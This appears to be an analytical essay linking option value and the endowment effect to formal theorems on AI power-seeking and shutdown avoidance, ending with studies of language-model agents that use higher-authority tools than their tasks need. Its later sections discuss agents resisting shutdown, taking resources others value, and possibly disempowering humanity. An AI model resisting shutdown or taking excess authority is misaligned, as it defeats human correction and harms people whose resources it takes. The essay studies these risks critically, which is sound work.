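|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns what the item is worth | The gap closes | The gap remains if parting with the item is itself a loss | The gap closes if it came from doubt about probabilities, but not if it came from conflicting criteria | The owner still holds out for the price it paid |
| Getting the item back becomes cheap | The owner sells more readily | Little change | Little change | No change |
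| Delay becomes impossible | Both limits move to the expected value | The gap remains | The gap remains | The owner still holds out |
| Keeping the item costs more | The owner lets go once the cost exceeds the expected benefit | The owner lets go, but only at a higher cost | The owner lets go when that is better by every standard it applies | The owner may keep paying, and each payment adds to the sunk cost |

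### Mugs, tokens and choosers

The best-known evidence for loss aversion comes from *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). The experimenters gave a good to half the people in a room, chosen at random, and let the other half try to buy it. If owning the good didn't change how much people valued it, about half the goods should have been sold.

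In an experiment at Cornell University, 44 students first traded tokens, each worth a stated amount of cash to its holder. Over three rounds they made 33 trades, exactly the number predicted. The experimenters then gave half the students a mug that cost $6 at the campus bookstore. Over four rounds, the students made only 20% of the predicted trades, and the median seller wanted more than twice what the median buyer would pay. The number of trades did not rise with practice. Economists use the term "endowment effect" for the extra value people place on a good because they own it.

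The token market showed that the students understood the rules and were not just haggling out of habit, but it did not rule out hedging, because the tokens had a known value. Someone who was hedging would also trade tokens freely but hesitate to trade a mug they were not sure they wanted.

A later comparison does separate the two explanations. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers had a mug, buyers could pay for one, and choosers could have either a mug or a sum of money. They repeated the experiment with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, leaving the price tags on the mugs. The table shows the median value of a mug to each group.

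| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

A seller and a chooser face the same choice, since both will leave with either a mug or the money. They have the same information and can buy or sell mugs later on the same terms, so hedging should lead them to name the same price. The difference between their prices makes up 94% of the gap between sellers and buyers at Simon Fraser and 70% at British Columbia. Hedging can therefore explain at most the remaining 6% and 30%, unless being given a mug changes what people expect of later trades. The sunk-cost error can't explain the difference between sellers and choosers either, because the sellers had paid nothing for their mugs. Loss aversion predicts this difference, and so does Masatlioglu and Ok's theory, because only the sellers have a current option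 to keep.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler thought the endowment effect reflected "a genuine effect of reference positions on preferences" rather than a mistake. On this view, a seller may be right to refuse $5 for a mug, because giving it up would hurt more than getting it would have pleased them.

Other economists doubt that the effect is so robust. Neilson and colleagues cite experiments from 2005 in which Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler made the gap disappear by carefully controlling the procedure. Plott and Zeiler attributed earlier gaps to participants' misconceptions. The token markets partly answer this, since the same students traded tokens almost perfectly, but someone who can price a token with a stated value may still not know how to price a mug. Neilson and colleagues also cite a review of 45 studies, which found that the ratio of selling prices to buying prices is higher for less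 ordinary goods. That suggests uncertainty plays some part, although it could do so through either hedging or loss aversion.

People can also be reluctant to trade when no money changes hands. Zeiler's *What explains observed reluctance to trade?* distinguishes a gap between buying and selling prices from an "exchange asymmetry", in which people are reluctant to swap a good they have received for another of comparable value. Knetsch found such an asymmetry in 1989 when he gave one class mugs and then offered to exchange them for chocolate. People can also favor an option merely because it is labeled as the existing state of affairs. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed this in 1988 by giving people hypothetical choices in which one option was sometimes described that way. Their experiments, which Xiao, Lam and colleagues later set out to replicate, were the first controlled demonstration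 of status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. A hedging agent would ignore the label unless it seemed to indicate that switching would be costly or hard to undo.

### Paying to keep useless doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested directly whether people give up too much to keep options open. Participants played a computer game with three rooms and had 100 clicks. Each click inside a room earned a random sum of money, and moving to another room used up a click. For some players, all three doors stayed open. For others, an unused door shrank with every click and disappeared permanently after 15, unless the player clicked on it to restore it.

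In the first experiment, with 157 people, each room paid 3 cents a click on average, so a player who knew this would have stayed in one room. Players whose doors stayed open switched rooms 7.5 times on average and gave up 8% of their possible earnings, while those whose doors could vanish switched 16.7 times and gave up 14%. This is not yet evidence of a mistake, because the players had to find out what the rooms paid, and those whose doors could vanish had good reason to look behind them soon.

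Shin and Ariely therefore told some players in a second experiment that all the rooms paid the same on average, and showed them how the payments varied. These players switched less overall, but vanishing doors affected them about as much as players who were told nothing. Some players visited a room for a single click and went straight back, which used up three clicks and taught them almost nothing. They did this about five times as often when doors could vanish. In a third experiment, charging 3 cents for each switch, on top of the lost click, reduced switching by 38%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. People thus seemed to switch less when switching cost more, as every explanation except the sunk-cost error predicts, but they still switched more when doors could vanish.

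The last experiment made doors recoverable. Some players could bring back a vanished door at a cost of 0, 6 or 30 cents.

| Version of the game | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Doors stay open | 6.1 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Doors vanish, free to bring back | 10.4 |
| Doors vanish, 6 cents to bring back | 13.0 |
| Doors vanish, 30 cents to bring back | 12.1 |

When a player can restore a door for nothing, keeping it open has no option value. Yet nearly two thirds of the extra switching remained, and the fall from 12.8 to 10.4 was too small to distinguish from chance. Shin and Ariely concluded that the players were averse to seeing options disappear, and that a wish for flexibility mattered less. The players' task was to earn as much as possible, and by that standard their behaviour was a mistake. It was also exploitable, because someone who gives up earnings to save a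 useless door will do so again the next time it starts to close.

People may value having a choice even when nothing threatens to take it away. *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon* (Savage, 2024) describes a 2003 study of choices involving nightclubs, savings accounts and casino games. Participants tended to favour an option that came with a further choice, even when the extra alternative was plainly worse.

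Keeping doors open may still be a sensible habit that works badly in this game. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, ran a version with nine options and found that people were more willing to abandon poor options when the differences between them were easier to see. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, asked whether people take account of how options change with use. An animal feeding on a patch of berries depletes it and soon needs another, whereas someone learning the violin improves with practice and so does better by sticking to it.

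Neth and colleagues had 63 students at the University of Göttingen play in three imaginary casinos, each with three slot machines in separate rooms. According to rumour, the machines in one casino paid less the longer a visitor stayed, those in another paid more, and those in the third did not change, but in fact none of them changed. For some students, a room closed after 15 clicks without a visit.

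In the casino with the steady reputation, the threat of closure raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The effect was much larger in the casino where machines supposedly ran down, which is where a spare room would be most useful. A hedging agent would respond in the same direction. But the threat also increased switching where machines supposedly improved with use, even though students there had good reason to settle in one room.

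Neth and colleagues suggested that even this remaining bias could be rational, because in real life people can rarely be sure that an option will never get worse. That may explain where the habit comes from, but it doesn't show that the habit helps people who know the rules. In the steady casino, the extra 3.4 switches reduced earnings only modestly, by about 190 points, or roughly 3% of a typical player's total.

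### Sellers who can change their minds

Zhao and Kling (2001), in *A new explanation for the WTP/WTA disparity*, presented experimental evidence for their theory that commitment costs cause the gap between buying and selling prices. A larger test by Kling, List and Zhao (2010), in *A Dynamic Explanation of the Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, started from a more realistic model, in which people can also trade in an outside market later. The limits are then:

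Buying limit = average value + value of being able to resell later − value of being able to buy later

Selling limit = average value + value of being able to sell later − value of being able to buy back later

Someone who buys a good now and resells it later sells in the same market as an owner who waits and then sells. Likewise, an owner who sells now and buys back later buys in the same market as someone who waits and then buys. So if buyers and sellers have the same expectations about the outside market, the most a buyer will pay equals the least an owner will accept, however uncertain the good's value is. These prices differed in the two-day example because a buyer could not resell on the second day, while an owner who waited could still sell.

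Hedging can still produce a gap if buyers and sellers have different expectations. Suppose a good is worth 10 on average, and being able to buy it later is worth 1.5 to everyone. If being able to sell it later is worth 2 to sellers but only 1 to buyers, buyers will pay at most 9.5 (10 + 1 − 1.5) and sellers will accept no less than 10.5 (10 + 2 − 1.5).

Kling and colleagues ran their experiments at sportscard shows, where collectors and dealers trade cards. In the first experiment, 41 people received a baseball card with a book value of about $12 and named a selling price, while 49 others received $12 and named a buying price. Under the auction rules, nobody could gain by misstating their value. Sellers asked for $12.37 on average and buyers offered $7.46. Participants also rated how hard it would be to buy or sell the card later, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (almost impossible). The next table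 groups those who answered both questions by whether they thought undoing the trade would be harder than delaying it.

| Undoing the trade compared with delaying it | Buyers' average price | Sellers' average price |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | $5.84 | $13.33 |
| Equally hard | $6.50 | $15.00 |
| Easier | $13.93 | $6.25 |

The top and bottom rows fit the theory. The bottom row is striking because neither loss aversion nor inertia would lead buyers to offer more than sellers ask. The middle row does not fit, since the two prices should be equal under the theory. Each average covers between 5 and 19 people, whose own answers determined their group and who may have differed in other ways. The bottom row does not show that anyone was open to a money pump, because the buyers and sellers were different people.

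The overall gap arose partly because buyers and sellers saw the same market differently. Buyers rated the difficulty of selling the card later at 2.41, and sellers rated it at 1.96. Kling and colleagues suggested that people like to believe their own position is a good one, or that sellers had just practised selling. Among people who traded at fewer than six shows a year, the ratings were 2.48 for buyers and 1.61 for sellers. Among those who traded at more than six, the ratings were 2.13 for buyers and 2.25 for sellers. That difference could easily be due to chance, although there were only eight people on each side. Attending shows for many years made no clear difference, so the experience that matters may be trading itself. This could be why four rounds of trading mugs had no effect.

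*The WTP/WTA Disparity* (Kling, List and Zhao, 2003), an earlier version of the paper, reported the same prices and concluded that commitment costs could "explain adequately" the causes and size of the gap. By 2010 the explanation was commitment costs combined with a behavioural anomaly, the difference in how buyers and sellers saw the market.

The second experiment varied the terms of sale instead of asking people about them. Each of 112 people received an unopened pack of cards that sold for about $3 and named a selling price. The average asking price was $4.66 on ordinary terms and $3.23, or 31% less, for people who could buy the pack back a week later at the price they had received. This is some of the clearest evidence that people hedge, because only the cost of reversing the sale had changed. A third group could keep the pack and sell it at a dealer's table the following week. They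 asked for $3.98, which was not significantly different from the ordinary price, although making delay easier should have raised it.

Neilson and colleagues studied the option to undo a trade in a laboratory, using an asset with a random cash value. When the value could fall anywhere within a range, selling prices exceeded buying prices by 5% of the average value for a narrow range and 11% for a wide one. The gap became statistically indistinguishable from zero when participants could pay to undo the trade after learning the value, even though the fee was 70% of the expected gain from trading. When the asset was a lottery ticket that paid either a fixed prize or nothing, the option to undo the trade had no clear effect. Loss aversion did not explain all the results either, since no single loss-aversion coefficient λ could account for the gaps in all four versions of the experiment without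 that option.

The sportscard figures give a rough estimate of how much hedging explains among people who planned to resell or trade the card. Sellers in this group asked for $2.33 more than buyers offered. Each extra point of expected difficulty in selling later was associated with a price $1.82 lower among buyers and $3.21 lower among sellers. The two sides' average ratings of that difficulty differed by 0.45 points, which would account for $0.82 to $1.44 of the gap, or 35% to 62%. That part of the gap is a rational response to a mistaken belief, since the card was equally hard to sell whoever held it. The gap was much larger, at $8.39, among people who planned to keep the card, and they had less reason to care about resale. Hedging thus seems to explain a substantial part of the reluctance of people who expect to trade again, but much less of the reluctance of people who have just been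 given a mug.

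## How the argument relates to the power-seeking theorems

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents have a reason to want resources even when they face no uncertainty, because money, computing time and continued existence are means to almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for the thesis in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In Bostrom's stock example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips can make more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if it does not value its own survival.

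Bostrom inferred that agents are likely to pursue these things because having them would be helpful. Gallow rejected this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow is not trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, a resource's holding value can be too low to justify the time and risk of acquiring it. An agent that would not spend years pursuing a fortune would still be unlikely to give up one it already had.

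The forum wiki page *instrumental convergence* describes a highly capable player at the start of a complicated game, who must choose between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. The player would very probably prefer to gather more later. But this choice only preserves a call option, because the player may find that no resource is worth what it takes to gather, and so gather nothing.

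### POWER and "most" reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the thesis into theorems. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses an action in each state, and the action determines the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns each state a numerical reward, which the agent collects when it visits that state. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields the highest expected total of these discounted rewards. V*(s) is that total for an agent starting in state s.

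Turner and colleagues took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and defined a measure of it:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over all future steps into an average per step, which keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, which for Turner and colleagues represents an observer's beliefs about what the agent wants. The agent knows its own reward function.

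Suppose an agent has a key. If it keeps the key, it can go to outcome a or outcome b and stay there. If it gives the key up, it goes to outcome c and stays there. The rewards at a, b and c are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent that has given up the key gets 1/2 per step on average, while one that has kept it gets the larger of the rewards at a and b, which averages 2/3. These averages are the POWER values of the two states, whatever the discount factor.

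POWER values depend on the distribution over reward functions. An observer who was sure that the agent wanted only c would assign more POWER to giving up the key. Turner and colleagues therefore asked what holds for "most" reward functions. In their sense, a claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states satisfy the claim as satisfy its opposite.

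For example, suppose the rewards at a, b and c are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in some order. Keeping the key is better in the four orders that put 0.9 at a or b, and giving it up is better in the other two. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, keeping the key is better in one of the three arrangements and makes no difference in the other two. The count gives every arrangement equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

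"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows that, for most reward functions, keeping the key leads to at least as much POWER as giving it up, and is optimal at least as often. This result applies when everything the agent could do after giving up the key has a counterpart among the things it could do after keeping it. The agent must also be unable to return to the choice or to reach the later outcomes by any other route.

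Whenever c has the highest reward, the proof swaps the rewards at a and c, which makes keeping the key better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour keeping the key as favour giving it up.

Models often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. Shutdown is then a single outcome, like c, while an agent that keeps running may have thousands of outcomes available. Turner and colleagues gave the example of the video game Pac-Man, in which the game ends when a ghost kills the player. For an agent that maximises only its long-run average reward, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them do not resemble the game's own scoring.

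An action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The state with more POWER gives access to every final outcome available from the other, plus one more. But the action that leads to less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the extra option is usually a detour.

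### What the key is worth

Two thirds of agents that know their values do best by keeping the key, because a, b and c are equally likely to be the best outcome. These agents keep the key to reach the outcome they most want, such as a, rather than to hedge. Two thirds is also how confident an observer should be that an unknown agent of this kind will keep the key, and the theorem on optimal actions is about this confidence.

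An agent that doesn't know its values, and won't learn them before it has to choose, expects every outcome to have a value of 1/2, so it is indifferent between keeping the key and giving it up.

Keeping the key is a hedge only if the agent will learn its values after deciding about the key but before choosing between a and b. Such an agent expects 2/3 from keeping the key and 1/2 from giving it up, so it will give up as much as 1/6 in expected value to keep it. It will also accept up to a one in four chance of ending up with nothing, because three quarters of 2/3 is 1/2.

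The difference in POWER is also 1/6. Like the first term of Fisher's formula for option value, POWER is an average of best values. The arithmetic is the same whether the average is over many agents that know what they want or over what one agent might learn about what it wants. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes the distribution over rewards as the agent's own beliefs about its rewards. On this reading, POWER measures what a state is worth to an agent that will learn its rewards before it next chooses.

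The two kinds of agent behave differently when keeping the key reduces their reward. The table shows the share of each kind that would keep it, with the reduction measured in reward per step.

| Cost of keeping the key | Agents that know their values | Agents that will learn them later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 0% |

Agents that will learn their values later have the same beliefs today, so they all make the same choice, while agents that already know their values make different choices. Those that favour keeping the key gain an average of 3/8 from keeping it, and the rest would lose an average of 1/4 from doing so. An agent that turns down a generous offer for the key is therefore more likely to have a definite use for it than to be hedging.

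Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also includes a model of an agent that does hedge. An AI starts work without knowing its objective, which a person tells it later. Until then, the AI does best by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives, so it has a reason to avoid damage it can't repair, such as breaking expensive equipment in a factory.

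The dissertation describes a related method, attainable utility preservation, that penalises an AI for changing its ability to carry out a range of other tasks. The penalty discourages gains in ability as well as losses, so it should favour keeping existing options without seeking new ones. Keeping options open can therefore make an agent less disruptive, depending on which options it keeps and what it does to keep them.

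### Irreversibility in both theories

The key affects POWER because the agent cannot undo its choice. Suppose instead that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most m steps, and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent in a worse state can then move to a better one and do whatever it would have done had it started there. It loses at most m in total reward compared with starting in the better state. POWER multiplies total reward by (1 − γ)/γ, so the difference in POWER between any two states approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

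If the trip takes five steps and the two states have the same average reward, the difference in POWER is at most 0.46 when γ is 0.9, 0.05 when γ is 0.99 and 0.005 when γ is 0.999. For states one step apart, Turner and colleagues proved that the difference is at most 1 − γ. With the key, where the choice is final, the difference stays at 1/6 for every discount factor.

Option value also depends on irreversibility, as the computing block example showed, but the two theories treat the difficulty of reversal differently. In the calculation above, returning takes only time, which hardly matters to a patient agent. If getting the key back used up something irreplaceable, the agent could never return to its original state, and a difference in POWER could remain however patient it was.

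### Keeping and seeking

POWER is a property of a state and doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Suppose an agent without the key can either pick it up without losing anything or walk away to c. It faces the same two futures as an agent deciding whether to give the key up, so the theorem applies in the same way. Under most reward functions, having the key is better, whether the agent already holds it or has to pick it up.

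Once the key has a price, hedging predicts a difference between buying it and keeping it. If the price is 0.3, an agent that will learn its values later does not buy the key, because the key is worth only 1/6 to it, but it does keep a key that it receives by luck.

The swapping argument also fails when the key has a price. Suppose the rewards at a, b and c are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. An agent that knows this should not buy the key for 0.3. It still should not if the rewards at a and c are swapped, because buying the key would then yield 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, while walking away would yield 0.4. Only 38% of agents that know their values would buy the key at this price, although a majority would favour having it for free.

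Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents with optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. They presented this as an extrapolation and did not prove it.

### Resources that cost nothing to take

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, dealt directly with taking resources. They asked what an agent would do to a part of the world it doesn't care about. Their model divides the world into regions, and the agent tries to maximise its utility, which is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. Resources from one region let the agent take further actions in others, and having more resources never makes it worse off.

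A "free lunch" is a series of actions that produces resources in a region without using any from elsewhere. A "cheap lunch" may need some resources to begin with but has no lasting cost, like solar panels that repay the energy spent on making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three theorems about an agent that could take such a lunch:

- If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the lunch is compatible with one of its optimal plans, at least one optimal plan involves exploiting the region.
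- If the resources would also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan involves exploiting the region.
- Every optimal plan still does so when the agent cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to get one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose its own region contains four 0s, and a neighbouring region that matters to other people contains four 1s. If the agent uses only its own region, it can burn two 0s and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the neighbours' bits instead, it can flip all four of its own and score 4. An agent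 that is indifferent to the neighbouring region therefore burns all of it. If the agent values each of the neighbours' 1s at w, burning them raises its score by 2 but also lowers it by 4w, so it leaves them alone only if w is at least a half.

This agent knows what it wants and has a use for every unit of energy, so it isn't hedging. But an uncertain agent would also take a potentially useful resource that it could acquire and keep without giving anything up, because holding the resource would have positive value.

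The theorems depend heavily on resources being easy to acquire. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the resources must be more useful to the agent than what it uses up in extracting them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought that a very powerful AI would easily meet this condition on Earth, where a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. They argued that more plentiful energy in space would not protect the Earth, because the AI could take both, and that it would trade with people only if trade brought in more than force. Their agent maximises its utility perfectly and can predict what its actions will do, and they acknowledged that the model doesn't show when a less capable agent would start to behave this way.

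### Agents that learn their goals in training

Real AI systems rarely act optimally, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimal choice. The agent's decision-making only has to be retargetable, which means that changing some parameters, such as the rewards, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. This is true of an agent that usually heads for the highest reward but sometimes errs, though not of one that gives up the key whatever the rewards are.

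If an arrangement of rewards leads an agent to choose c, swapping the reward at c with the reward at a or b gives two arrangements that lead it to keep the key. Excluding ties, at least two thirds of arrangements therefore favour keeping it. With n such swaps, the share is at least n/(n + 1), so this minimum rises with the number of swaps. Turner summarised the result by saying that a larger proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

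Training also limits which goals an agent may have. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered only goals that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. Many goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so the agent could have learned to want the coin or to want to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

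Krakovna and Kramar then considered a trained agent that arrives in an unfamiliar state, where it can shut down or carry on. Training places no constraint on the rewards of states that the agent has never visited, so exchanging those rewards leaves its behaviour in training unchanged. If shutting down is best under some goal, exchanging the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can revisit makes carrying on better, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly but can shut down only once. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

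This result assumes that training gives the agent a goal, in effect chosen at random from the compatible ones. It also assumes that the agent cares a great deal about the distant future and cannot return from the new state to any state it visited in training. If it could return, the rewards fixed by training might affect its choice. Krakovna and Kramar listed these assumptions and hoped that others would relax them. Their agent, like the one in the original theorem, knows its goal. The uncertainty is about which goal training will have produced.

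### Why more choices need not mean more resources

Gallow examined instrumental convergence by supposing that an agent's desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. An agent facing a single choice between two actions is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. If it had to choose, in a single decision, between keeping the key to reach a and giving it up to reach c, it would be equally likely to do either. The bias in the key example therefore comes entirely from the later choice between a and b.

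Gallow found the same bias in a game called "Take or Wait?". Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and the agent's desires are random, it has a one in five chance of liking the first prize best, so it has a four in five chance of waiting. Gallow also found that agents with random desires tend to favour actions that leave less to chance, and in many cases to preserve their present desires. But Gallow found no general bias towards survival or resources.

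One of Gallow's examples shows how a bias towards later choices can work against survival. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying and further choices if it lives. In a simplified version, an agent that survives a single round chooses between two more outcomes, and all the outcomes, including death, have independent random values between 0 and 1. The average value of playing is 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 2/3 ≈ 0.64, and 64% of agents do best by playing. This is because playing offers more choices than the safe option, and agents with random desires are as likely to want death as any other outcome.

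Gallow doubted that a world without people would offer an AI more choices, because other agents constantly present it with new decisions. Considering many options also takes time, and having them can make others resentful. An action can also be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say it.

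The best reply, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), is that a surviving agent can usually do nothing and so bring about roughly what would have happened if it had died. If so, surviving adds options without removing any, and an agent that cares only about results loses nothing by surviving. In Gallow's game, by contrast, the safe option removes every later choice. The reply is convincing when staying alive, or keeping a resource, leaves the other outcomes available. It doesn't apply to an agent with desires about its own existence, or to a resource that takes effort or other resources to keep.

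### When nobody can say which option gives more power

Tarsney defended a limited version of instrumental convergence. In Tarsney's model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that lead to a final outcome. Each plan gives a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney defined "wider" in four precise ways and, for each, worked out how an agent with random goals would choose between two options.

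| What the more powerful option offers | How an agent with random goals chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely than not to take it |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| The first case, but only after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to take it as not |
| The second case, but only after relabelling the outcomes | More likely than not to take it |

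Keeping the key rules out c, so it offers everything that giving it up does, and more, only if the outcomes are relabelled. This is why a third of agents that know their values do better without the key. If an agent with the key could still go to c later, keeping the key would offer that wider range without relabelling, and no agent would do worse by keeping it. A hedging agent would then expect 3/4, the average of the largest of three rewards, and the key would be worth 1/4 to it instead of 1/6. Most of the resources in the earlier examples are like this, since the agent can discard them later with little or no loss.

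Many pairs of options fit none of the four descriptions, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what agents with unknown goals tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and then draws at random from the other nine. Another lets the agent make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

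An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, because it is then certain of a good result. Boosting a good outcome would give it an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to boost it, because this gives a 1/4 chance of getting it, compared with 1/9 from ruling out another outcome. So neither option gives more power in a sense that holds for both agents.

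This limits what an observer can predict, but a hedging agent can still choose, because it has its own beliefs about what it may come to want and can use them to work out the expected value of each option. An observer who knew how agents acquired their goals could make much the same calculation.

Tarsney also provided the best reply to the objection that an incomplete ranking makes instrumental convergence useless for prediction. The ability to bring about any outcome with certainty ranks at or near the top in all four senses, and nearly complete control is almost as attractive. An AI with a good chance of such control would be tempted to pursue it, unless its other prospects were already very good or the pursuit required a very large sacrifice. An AI in a world of many competing powers would have no realistic chance of anything close to that and might lose options it valued by pursuing power,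 so instrumental convergence would be of little use in predicting its behaviour.

One agent's power need not come at another's expense, either. Tarsney imagined some friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that if any one of them suggested a topping, the rest would accept it. Each friend therefore has complete power over the order. Conflict arises only when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

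### From keeping options to catastrophe

Thorstad argued that even if most agents would seek some power, it doesn't follow that they would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that AI agents would cause a catastrophe has to show that the agents would lack such concerns or override them.

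One of Thorstad's three objections to using the theorem of Turner and colleagues in that argument is that the theorem supports a claim about avoiding shutdown. That claim helps explain why people might be unable to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that any AI would try. The best reply is that people rely on being able to switch a system off when its goals turn out to be wrong in any way. If most goals lead an AI to resist shutdown, designers cannot count on correcting their mistakes. That is a reason for caution, although it leaves open how far an AI would go in resisting.

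The second objection is that if counting options predicted behaviour, designers would have an easy remedy. They could replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world offers three outcomes. If all 100 have independent random values, 97% of agents do best by entering Dreamland. If agents see no difference between Dreamland's states, it counts as one of four outcomes, and only a quarter of agents do best by entering.

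Thorstad thought a sophisticated agent would probably see little difference between the dreams, but added that the original argument also depends on counting states. A defender can answer that we should count the states an agent's goals are likely to distinguish, and that most goals distinguish many more things in the world than in a dream. This is plausible, but it relies on knowledge of what agents want, which cannot be derived from the mathematics alone.

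Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us little about how the agent will behave. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would produce a robber, but that doesn't make Thorstad likely to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes would increase the number of arrangements that favour a life of crime without making such a life more likely.

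Krakovna and Kramar offer the best answer to this objection, because they rearrange only the rewards that training leaves open. But their answer is incomplete, because training could make some of the goals it leaves open much more likely than others. An agent that learned to care about people in familiar situations might well care about them in new ones too. Whether it would depends on how training works, which we can't determine by counting goals.

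Tarsney added that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Arguing for precaution therefore takes less evidence than arguing that catastrophe is likely, but it still requires some reason to think the probability is substantial. Tarsney did not claim to have shown that the goals of real AI systems would be anything like random.

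Hedging adds little to the case for catastrophe if the agent cares about the harm it would do. In the key example, a hedging agent would give up the key if keeping it did damage that the agent counted as a loss of more than 1/6. An agent indifferent to the damage would keep the key however great the damage was, whether it was hedging or knew exactly what it wanted the key for.

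## What experiments on AI agents show

If option value influences AI agents, they should keep resources that come to them by chance when they are free to return them. They should do so more often when a resource is hard to regain and they don't yet know whether it will be useful. Keeping a resource is not enough to show this influence, because an agent that has a definite use for it, or that favours whatever it already has, would keep it too.

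No known study from 2025 or 2026 measures this asymmetry in AI agents, but researchers have measured related behaviour in language-model agents, which are language models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. Some experiments examine agents that use more authority than they need, or that break rules to get credits or computing time. In others, models name buying and selling prices.

### Idle processes and excess authority

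Agents often tie up computing time that nobody is using, but this is not necessarily the model's choice. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) analyses more than 40,000 problem reports from six software frameworks for running agents. One recurring fault was "zombie" processes, which remain after they stop doing useful work. In a test, a scheduler that removes them cut the number of zombie agents from 29 to zero. Some idle time is deliberate. *Agents are sessions, not requests* (Williams and Nardini, 2026) explains that a coding agent's workspace can stay open for a developer's whole working day, although the agent works only after a prompt arrives. A workspace left open may therefore reflect the engineers' design more than the model.

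Using a powerful tool is more clearly a choice. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, with six tools for each task. Any of the six could do the task, but three carried more authority than it required. To look up a calendar entry, for example, an agent could use a tool that read only the calendar or one that could also reach emails and files. Six of the models each used a high-authority tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all the narrower ones. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for three others, including GPT-5.2.

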